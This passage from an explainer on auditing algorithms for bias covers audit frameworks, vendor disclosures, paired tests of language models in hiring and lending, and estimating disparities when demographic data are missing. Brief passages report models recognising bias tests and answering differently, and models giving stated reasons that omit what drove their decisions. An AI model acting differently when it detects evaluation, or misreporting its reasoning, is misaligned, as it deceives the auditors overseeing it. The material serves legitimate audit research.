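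Averages can hide rare but serious failures, so Raji and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing, in which the auditor feeds the model inputs designed to trigger the failures on the list. The city's auditor copies a real application and changes one detail at a time, such as the surname or the number of children. A woman who has fled a violent partner may leave the "previous landlord" field blank. If leaving it blank moves her from 300th place to 2,900th, she loses her interview and the model fails the third pass mark, even if there are too few people like her to change any group's average.

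### The report and the launch decision

The audit report sets out the decision, the measures, the pass marks and the results, with the counts behind every percentage and a list of what the vendor did not supply. Raji and colleagues also propose keeping a "design history file", as medical device makers already do, so that others can reconstruct who decided what and why.

Before deciding whether to buy the model that failed, the city should run the same test on its present system. If the date of an application is unrelated to risk, interviewing the first tenth of the queue reaches about 10 per cent of the households that will become homeless, in both groups. The model would reach 35 per cent of the disabled households that will become homeless and 60 per cent of the others. Rejecting it outright would therefore leave more disabled people homeless than using it would, although using it would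 still give them a lower chance of being interviewed than other applicants at the same risk.

It is probably best to make the vendor repair the model before the city signs the contract, when the city has the most leverage. The auditor should then test the new version on a different year's applications, because a vendor that knows the test cases can tune the model to them. If the council launches a model that still fails, it should say so and explain why, rather than quietly lower the pass marks. In Raji and colleagues' examples, the company could launch the smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces and switching it off by default, but it might have to cancel a tool for predicting child abuse, where a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. Approval covers only the version the auditor tested, and the city still has to monitor the model in use.

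### Frameworks and standards

Most of this procedure follows the internal audit process of Raji and colleagues, which has five stages. In scoping, auditors review the system's purpose and whom it might affect. In mapping, they interview staff and start the list of failures. In artifact collection, they gather documents such as datasheets and model cards. They then test the system. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and plan repairs. The process was designed for a company's own staff, who can inspect the training data and question the engineers. A city that buys a finished product needs the vendor's help to do either. Raji and colleagues also concede that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

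*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing. An independent auditor works through a public list of criteria, each specific enough to check. The company usually does the testing itself and submits the evidence, which the auditor verifies, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. For New York City's law on hiring software, the list has eight main criteria on disparate impact, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The company must justify what it counts as a selection, disclose its impact ratios and show that somebody is accountable for bias. But the main criteria do not set a minimum impact ratio, so a hiring tool with a ratio of 0.71, like the housing model's, could in principle satisfy them. Staff of BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits, wrote the framework and acknowledge that companies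 can shop around for a lenient auditor.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a looser approach. Its voluntary *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the city, these would mean making somebody responsible for the model, describing how officers will use it, testing it and acting on the results. The framework lists "fair with harmful biases managed" among the traits of trustworthy AI but lets each organisation choose its own tests. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" stands for super intelligence), which keeps the four functions.

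Three formal standards are related to these audits. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an "AI management system", which is the set of policies, responsibilities and risk assessments an organisation uses to control its AI. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for those bodies, such as what their auditors must know. A certificate covers how a vendor manages its AI, so the housing vendor could hold one and still sell the model that failed. IEEE 7003 (2024) deals with bias directly. Developers who follow it identify the people a system affects, check whether the data represent them, and record their decisions in a "bias profile" that they update over the system's life.

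| | Who audits | Against what | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | The company's own audit team | The company's principles | Whatever the company chooses |
| Criterion audit | An independent auditor | Public criteria based on a law or standard | The result on each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's opinion |
| NIST framework | Usually the organisation itself | Goals the organisation adapts to its own needs | Whatever the organisation chooses |
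| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Requirements for managing AI | Usually the certificate, without the findings |
| IEEE 7003 | The developer or an outside assessor | Required steps for finding and recording bias | The bias profile, if the developer shares it |

The criterion audit gives the city the most protection against a vendor that evaluates its own system, provided that the criteria set the largest disparity a system can have and still pass.

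### What vendors tell public buyers

Whichever framework it follows, the city depends on the vendor for much of its evidence. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information vendors volunteer. The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly local US governments, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI to public agencies. Two reviewers scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3, and the team interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

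Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. For training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of these named a measure. Other vendors gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

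The interviews help explain the gaps. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Others feared competitors would obtain their methods through public-records requests. Vendors that build on another company's model often do not know what data it was trained on.

The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a low score does not show that a product is biased. The products also included chatbots and tools for reviewing building permits, and companies that sell models for ranking people may disclose more. But vendors left out the information a bias auditor needs most. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely instead on security or ISO certificates as a sign of good practice, although no comparable certificate exists for bias.

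They advise buyers to treat the form as the start of a conversation and to add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer could ask who the reviewers are, how often they overrule the system and for which applicants. The city in the housing example could also make a trial run a condition of the contract. It would send the vendor the 4,000 old applications without the outcomes, and the vendor would send back the scores. The city could then compare the groups itself without the vendor having to reveal how its model works.

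## How can outsiders test a system they cannot see inside?

Researchers, journalists and rejected applicants cannot insist on a trial, as a city can before it signs a contract, and they usually have no right to see the vendor's code or data. What they can conclude depends on how much access they get.

### Levels of access

Suppose a campaign group suspects that a supermarket chain's screening software marks down older applicants. If the group has only public outputs, it might collect rejection emails from volunteers. Ten rejections of well-qualified people over fifty would justify a closer look, but the group could not calculate a selection rate without knowing who else applied.

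Black-box queries let auditors submit their own applications and change one detail at a time. If they change only the date of birth and the score falls, the date of birth caused the fall. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, because queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system and are easy to repeat. Queries do not show how many real applicants lose out, because that depends on who applies.

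Decision records show what happened to real applicants. Outsiders who obtain them can compare selection rates by age, as ProPublica compared COMPAS scores by race after its records request. But a difference in selection rates might be due to age or to something else, such as who can work night shifts.

Access to a model's internals means access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this white-box access and gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence of even treatment than a set of sample answers. The campaign group could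 look for traces of age in the same way.

Access to documents and staff, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, can reveal where a problem came from. For example, the group might learn that the vendor trained its model on data from a chain that had mostly hired students.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are not enough to audit a system. Auditors cannot try every possible application, so they test the ones they think of. This can prove that a fault exists but cannot rule out faults. They also cannot examine a model separately from the filters around it. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because its answers often do not match how it reached the decision. Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to address vendors' fears for their trade secrets: remote access that does not let auditors copy the model, supervised work on the vendor's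 premises, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

These are good reasons to distrust query results that show no bias. They matter less when auditors want to know whether a name or an age changes a particular decision, because queries can test this directly.

### The paired test, step by step

A paired test of software works like the housing studies of the 1970s, except that the auditor sends two files instead of two people. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on fourteen large language models, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

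The researchers first wrote applications for four matched pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in all. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers drew the names at random from published lists so that one unusual name could not decide the result.

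Each model received one application at a time, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. In most pairs both candidates got the same answer, and those pairs do not affect the gap. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 953 pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a yes and 443 in which only the Black-named candidate did. Across all 24,024 pairs, the difference in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

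The last step is to work out whether chance could explain the gap. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split, where b and c are the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance alone, this figure would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. Because the four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, Gao and colleagues also drew new samples from the original set of advertisements 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 1.8 to 2.4 points.

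Auditors who ask a model to rank several candidates also have to shuffle the order in which the candidates are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first. This effect was about twice as large as any demographic effect in the same rankings, although chance could explain the difference in size.

Comparing more than two groups can also make chance differences look like bias. In an early draft of *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. They later proved that chance alone gives a ratio of about 2.25, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers.

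### Testing a single decision

These tests estimate an average, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring each real application twice. For the second score, the auditor replaces the protected traits and their close proxies with the values of the most favoured group. The difference is

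Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

where s(x) is the original score and s(x′) the score after the replacement. Suppose the cut-off is 60. An applicant who scored 57 would have scored 62 after the replacement, so Δ is −5 and the protected traits or their proxies cost her an interview. Another applicant scored 30 and would have scored 38. His Δ is larger, at −8, but the employer would have rejected him anyway, so the audit flags only her case.

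Barach tried the method on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Reviewers who used it to choose which 5 per cent of decisions to check would have found 55 per cent of the people harmed, compared with 6 per cent if they had chosen by group membership. Barach also tried it on COMPAS, but neither data set contained hiring decisions. The method needs only two queries per decision, but it misses any proxy that the auditor leaves off the list. Correcting the flagged decisions did not close the gap between groups, because supposedly neutral features such as education still carried information about protected traits.

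### Early tests of language models

Outsiders can rarely query a commercial hiring product, so most researchers test the language models that such products could be built on. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) examined three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Software can compare these lists to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description.

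Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and added a name to the top of each résumé. The first name suggested a Black or white man or woman, and the surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job, they selected the tenth of the résumés that each AI model scored as the closest match and checked whether the groups were equally represented. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. White men came out ahead of Black men in all 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation.

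The result depended heavily on the choice of names. To mimic the US population, the main test used white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 per cent of tests and white names in 22.2 per cent. The main test is closer to what real applicants would experience, but the second is better at separating the effect of race from the effect of how common a name is.

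For lending, the best-known early test is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), which Bowen, Stein and colleagues first released in 2024. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have reduced the chance of approval by the same amount. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

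Few lenders would tell a model an applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues signalled race through names instead of stating it, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. When they used cities with large or small Black populations, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant. All eight models they tested suggested higher rates for applicants labelled Black. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, also gave a usable answer for only 74 per cent of the files labelled Black but nearly all of those labelled white. An auditor who discarded files without a usable answer would have missed that difference.

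### Newer models and more realistic tasks

Later hiring tests have mostly found smaller gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction. These are some of the race gaps that Gao and colleagues measured, in percentage points. A positive figure means a gap in favour of white names.

| Model | White minus Black callback rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 |
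| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) |

None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and ten of the twelve also tested for sex favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained models to behave acceptably. That is plausible, but their sample contains only one model from before 2024. Morla and colleagues also found a small effect in hiring, where names suggesting white men received the lowest scores.

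Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that measured bias can depend heavily on the task. When they told models not to discriminate, the race gap almost disappeared in a simple screening task. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the race gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the diversity language from the company description made little difference.

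The models' explanations did not help detect this. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they altered the demographic signal. None of its stated reasons mentioned race or sex, which supports Casper and colleagues' warning about explanations.

Vohra and Ravikiran found even less when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. About two of their 36 planned comparisons should look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and none remained significant. They also tested the method by planting artificial disparities. It recovered large ones well but was unreliable for the smallest. They could rule out a hiring penalty as large as those in earlier work, but their lending and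 triage rankings were not precise enough to rule out penalties of that size.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to estimate each candidate's pay. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent on average. Part of the gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A smaller test of four of the models kept the wording identical except for the name, title and pronouns. Three models still gave the male versions higher estimates when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when it described a senior expert.

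Recent evidence does not show that language models generally mark down Black applicants when screening résumés, or that the models are neutral, since a model might shortlist women more often and still suggest lower salaries for them. The evidence on lending is more limited, and the large gaps that Bowen and colleagues found came from models that developers have since replaced.

### Do names measure race or class?

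A name that sounds Black may also suggest a poorer family, so a model that penalises it could be reacting to class. Morla and colleagues checked what models inferred from their test names and found that the inferences about social class correlated with race.

Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing names more carefully. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models distribute charitable aid, uses 40 full names that survey respondents had rated as close to average for competence and hard work. The names for each racial group have an average competence rating between 3.20 and 3.33 on a five-point scale. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same names. However, names with similar competence ratings may still give different impressions of class.

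Another reply is to signal race with something other than a name. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college alumni network. Some models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, so the researchers then used their access to the models' internals. They located the pattern of activations that distinguished Black from white people in unrelated texts and neutralised it, and the college gap shrank. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race, and queries alone could not have provided it.

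The distinction may not matter much for an employer, because a guess about an applicant's parents is no better a reason for rejection than a guess about the applicant's race. An auditor should still report the result as an effect of names, and attribute it to race only with further evidence. Name tests can also miss bias that comes from other signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details.

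### Are invented files realistic?

Invented candidates may have unlikely combinations of qualifications, and a model may treat an obvious test differently from real work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that a system's answers to an auditor accurately show how it would behave in practice, but this is less certain for language models. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. When the models were asked afterwards what the request had been for, they described it as a fairness test in 89 per cent of cases. The ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby.

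Auditors can disguise a bias test so that the model is less likely to recognise it. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the candidates in each ranking different qualifications and rotated the names, so that every group had strong and weak applications equally often. The models then described only 2 per cent of the requests as fairness tests.

Auditors can also start from real files, as Bowen and colleagues did. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) extends this approach to the reasons for refusing a mortgage. It tests four models on matched pairs of real applications, with 267,936 evaluations in total, and compares the models' reasons with the codes that lenders recorded. Such an audit could show, for example, that a model gives debt as the reason for refusing one applicant and missing paperwork as the reason for refusing an identical one.

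Testing a language model, even with real files, does not test the products built on it. Vendors add their own instructions, filters and cut-offs, and any of these could create or remove a disparity. Audits of real applicants' records include those effects, but auditors cannot control how the applicants differ.

### What if the prompt or the model changes?

Small changes to a test can have large effects on its results. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks found that similar instructions stopped working once the task became realistic. A critic could reasonably question whether results from last year's model and a researcher's prompt apply to the software an employer uses today.

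Results from one version or prompt may reveal very little about another, so an auditor should test the deployed version with the deployed prompt wherever possible and repeat the test after every change. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since Morla and colleagues could run their benchmark for less than ten dollars per model. An auditor who does not know the prompt can try several and publish all the results. A gap that keeps the same direction across them, as the salary gap did in 48 versions of the analysis by Keita and colleagues, is less likely to be caused by the design of one test.

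Some apparent instability comes from the auditor's own mistakes. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the race gap seemed to reverse, with a shift of 0.32 points. They then noticed that they had attached the Black and white names in that part of the test to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the shift was 0.01 points.

Commercial products are harder for outsiders to test because a vendor can replace the model without telling anyone. Outsiders should at least record the date of every query and keep the test files so that they can send the same applications again later.

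## How are disparities measured when demographic data are missing or groups are small?

Auditors choose each candidate's race or sex in a paired test, but when they work from real applicants' records, they have to find out each person's group, and the records often lack that information.

### Why the data are missing

Sometimes the law restricts the collection or use of demographic data. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that American credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but can only invite applicants, not require them, to state their race for compliance checks. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on that list, so a European auditor may be able to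 compare men with women but not one ethnic group with another.

In other cases, demographic data are missing because nobody asked for them or people declined to answer. Galdón-Clavell found that 24 per cent of records at the Barcelona job-matching service lacked gender and 14.5 per cent lacked country of origin. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 bias audits published under New York City's hiring law, and 83 per cent of them reported that race or sex was missing for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

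When demographic data are missing, an auditor can ask people for them, infer them, link the records to official statistics, or report the range of results that the missing data allow.

The simplest method is to ask people for their demographic data, but those who answer may not be typical. Applicants who fear discrimination may be less willing to state their race, for example. Gerchick and colleagues recommend also calculating the selection rate of those who did not answer. If an employer selects 50 per cent of the applicants who stated their race and 30 per cent of those who did not, its impact ratios by race exclude the group with the lower selection rate.

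### Inferring race from a name and address

The best-known method of inference in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census tables to combine two facts, how common a surname is within each racial group and what share of the people in an area belong to each group:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

Suppose 1 in 100 Black Americans and 1 in 400 white Americans have a certain surname, and an applicant with that name lives in an area that is 20 per cent Black and 80 per cent white. Multiplying the surname's frequency in each group by the group's share of the area gives 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for Black and 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.002 for white, so the applicant is equally likely to be Black or white. In an area that is 60 per cent Black and 40 per cent white, the products are 0.006 and 0.001, and the probability that the applicant is Black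 rises to 86 per cent.

The formula assumes that within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is not quite true. The census counts both Vietnamese and Indian Americans as Asian, for instance, but they have different surnames and often live in different places. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that the census often undercounts racial minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. A paper on measuring bias at LinkedIn, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), cites evidence that BISG is less accurate for younger people and also describes an extension that uses first names. These methods don't help with measuring disparities by disability, because a name and address hardly predict whether someone is disabled.

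### How the guesses distort a disparity

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car loan company. The case was controversial, partly because later studies found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities. Chen and colleagues explained what causes this exaggeration.

This example is adapted from theirs. A lender has 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood (70 white, 30 Black) and 100 from a poor one (30 white, 70 Black). It approves everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody from the poor one. The true approval rates are 70 per cent for white applicants and 30 per cent for Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses might assume that each applicant belongs to the more common race in their neighbourhood. The auditor would then count all the approved applicants as white and all the refused ones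 as Black, and report a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead. Each applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 70 per cent white and 30 per cent Black, and the percentages are reversed for the poor one. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats white and Black applicants from the same neighbourhood alike. If it favoured white applicants within each neighbourhood, approving 80 per cent of white and 60 per cent of Black applicants in the rich one, and 30 and 10 per cent in the poor one, the true gap would still be 40 points, but weighting would understate it.

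| Gap in approval rates, in points | True | Likelier race | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender treats neighbours alike | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lender favours white applicants over their neighbours | 40 | 58 | 23 |

Weighting therefore understates the gap when a lender treats Black applicants worse than white applicants from the same street, which is the case that should worry an auditor most.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, using about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which the applicants' stated race was on record. When they guessed race from the address alone, assigning the more likely race overstated the gaps and weighting understated them. However, the true figure will not always lie between the two estimates, because both methods can exaggerate the gap if a lender favours Black applicants over their white neighbours. Classifying only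 the applicants whose race seems nearly certain does not solve the problem either. A 90 per cent threshold excluded 63 per cent of the mortgage applications and increased the overstatement.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents BIRDiE, a newer method that replaces the assumption behind weighting. BIRDiE assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways. This is plausible for a credit model that never receives the name, but less so for a recruiter or a language model that reads it on a résumé.

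Every such method needs an assumption like this. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot determine a disparity. In the second version of the example, the auditor would see 74 approvals in the rich neighbourhood and 16 in the poor one. Those totals are consistent with any gap from 82 points in favour of white applicants to 2 points in favour of Black applicants. BISG is good enough for deciding which lenders to examine more closely, but fining or clearing a lender requires better evidence.

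### Linking to official records

Some governments already hold the missing data. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a points score to choose which students to check for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. The score depended on a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. DUO had no data on ethnicity, so it asked the national statistics office for figures on students' countries of birth and origin. The office analysed the data in a secure environment, rounded group sizes to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups of fewer than ten people. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit used these figures without seeing any individual student's background.

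This worked unusually well because the score was simple. Education, age and distance, each in a few bands, made 160 possible combinations. The office could give the share of students with a non-European background in each. Everyone in a combination got the same score, so weighting by those shares introduces little error beyond the rounding. A model with hundreds of inputs would split the students into groups too small for the office to publish their shares. Even for DUO, the figures could not show whether inspectors treated students with the same score differently.

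### Reporting a range

If an auditor cannot fill the gaps, the audit can still state how much they matter. Suppose a group has 100 known applicants, of whom the employer selected 45, and the top group's selection rate is 0.5. The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assuming that all of them belong to this group and that the employer rejected them all or selected them all. With x applicants of unknown group,

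selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Here the selection rate is between 45/150 = 0.30 and 95/150 = 0.63. Dividing by 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.6 and 1.27, so the employer might be well below the four-fifths threshold or might favour the group.

The range narrows if the auditor knows whom the employer selected, which employers usually record even when they do not know applicants' race. If the employer selected 20 of the 50 applicants whose race is unknown, the worst case is that the 30 it rejected all belong to the group, and the best case is that the 20 it selected do. An auditor could also assume that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. If the group makes up a fifth of the known applicants, the auditor would count 10 of the 50 as members.

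| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 50 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| The employer selected 20 of them | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 10 belong to the group, outcomes unknown | 0.82 | 1.00 |

All these figures keep the top group's rate fixed at 0.5. The true range is wider, because some of the 50 might belong to the top group and change its rate.

Gerchick and colleagues examined the New York audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 on the widest assumption, and 28 per cent on the assumption of an equal mix. They consider both assumptions unlikely to hold, so neither figure estimates how many of the tools are biased. Still, readers can conclude little from a published ratio of 0.9 unless they know how many applicants it leaves out.

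The ranges are widest for the smallest groups. If only four applicants are known to be Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and the employer selected two of them, 50 applicants of unknown race could put the group's impact ratio anywhere from 0.07 to 1.93. New York's rules let an audit omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and the published audits often omitted Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

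### How many people does a test need?

Even when demographic data are complete, a disparity is hard to distinguish from chance if the groups are small. Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of another, an impact ratio of 0.76. With 50 applicants in each group, the z-test described earlier gives about 1.2, a result chance could easily produce. With 500 in each, the same rates give 3.8, which chance would rarely produce.

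A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real disparity of a given size. If the employer's underlying rates are 50 and 38 per cent, an audit with 50 applicants per group will find a significant difference less than one time in four. Raising that probability to four in five takes about 270 applicants per group. A finding of no significant disparity in a small group is therefore very weak evidence of fairness, and a small employer could get that result year after year while treating one group worse.

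A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. With 50 applicants per group, the interval runs from about 7 points in favour of the second group to 31 points against it. With 500 per group, it runs from 6 to 18 points against it. Galdón-Clavell reported that the Barcelona service shortlisted non-binary candidates at 0.295 times the men's rate, but cautioned that the figure came from a sample of only 285. For small samples, the audit used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of a result directly instead of using an approximation that works only for larger numbers. This prevents false precision but does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few people in the sample.

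An auditor can get more data by waiting or by pooling several years or similar jobs, but pooling can hide a disparity in a single year or job. If the auditor can query the system, a paired test is often better because the auditor can invent as many applicants as the test needs.

### Many subgroups, many tests

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A model approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, so a test of sex or race alone finds no disparity. Real cases are less extreme. At the Barcelona service, men and women did about equally well overall, but women aged 46 to 55 had an impact ratio of 0.77.

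Testing every combination of demographic traits quickly multiplies the number of subgroups. Two sexes, six racial groups, five age bands and disability status make 120. An employer with 3,000 applicants would have an average of 25 in each subgroup, enough to detect only very large gaps. Even if the system treated everyone alike, about six of the 120 tests would show a statistically significant gap at the usual 5 percent level.

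Statisticians correct for this in two main ways. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 120 tests, a gap would need a z of about 3.5 instead of 1.96 to count as significant, which makes false alarms rare but misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor flags. When Bommasani and colleagues applied it to their hiring data, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants fell from 17.6 to 10.6 per cent, and against Hispanic applicants from 6.1 to 0.8 per cent. Some of the positions that dropped out may well have had real disparities but too few applicants to confirm them. An auditor who is more worried about missing discrimination than about false alarms can use Benjamini–Hochberg to list possible disparities, then test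 only those on new applicants.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Kearns and colleagues suggest searching for the worst-treated subgroup instead of testing every subgroup separately. They score each subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. In their example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below average, so they score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A subgroup with the same gap but only 1 per cent of the population would score 0.005. Some discount for size is necessary because a gap in a tiny group could easily be due to chance. But the discount also means the search can miss severe treatment of a very small minority, so an auditor should separately test any group of particular concern.

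The auditor runs the search by training a second model to predict the first model's decisions from protected traits alone. If the second model does better than a constant guess, the rule it has learned describes a subgroup that the system treats differently. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst subgroup is essentially the same problem as learning such a rule. In the worst case no known method can do this in a reasonable time, but ordinary machine-learning methods often succeed in practice, and the researchers used them on a crime data set with 18 protected attributes. The auditor has to limit the search to fairly simple rules, because an unrestricted search could always "discover" a group made up of the people whom the system happened to get wrong.

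Unlike this search, Algorithm Audit's clustering tool does not require data on protected traits. It starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most, grouping people by their recorded characteristics, until further splits would make the clusters too small. It then compares the clusters using the 20 per cent of records it set aside at the start, and applies a Bonferroni correction. Holstege and colleagues showed in simulations that these two precautions keep the tool from reporting differences that do not exist.

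Holstege and colleagues tried the tool on data from 214,599 Dutch students from 2014. It found three clusters, in which DUO's score had rated 3, 19 and 50 per cent of students as high risk. Official statistics suggested that 10, 17 and 41 per cent of the students in those clusters had a non-European background, so the share was larger in clusters that were rated high risk more often. Without those statistics, an auditor would have learned only that the score flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, which was already clear from its rules. The tool should be more useful for a complicated model, whose effects nobody can work out from its rules. The researchers regard it as a starting point for experts and accept that it cannot establish discrimination on its own.

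### The EU's exception for sensitive data

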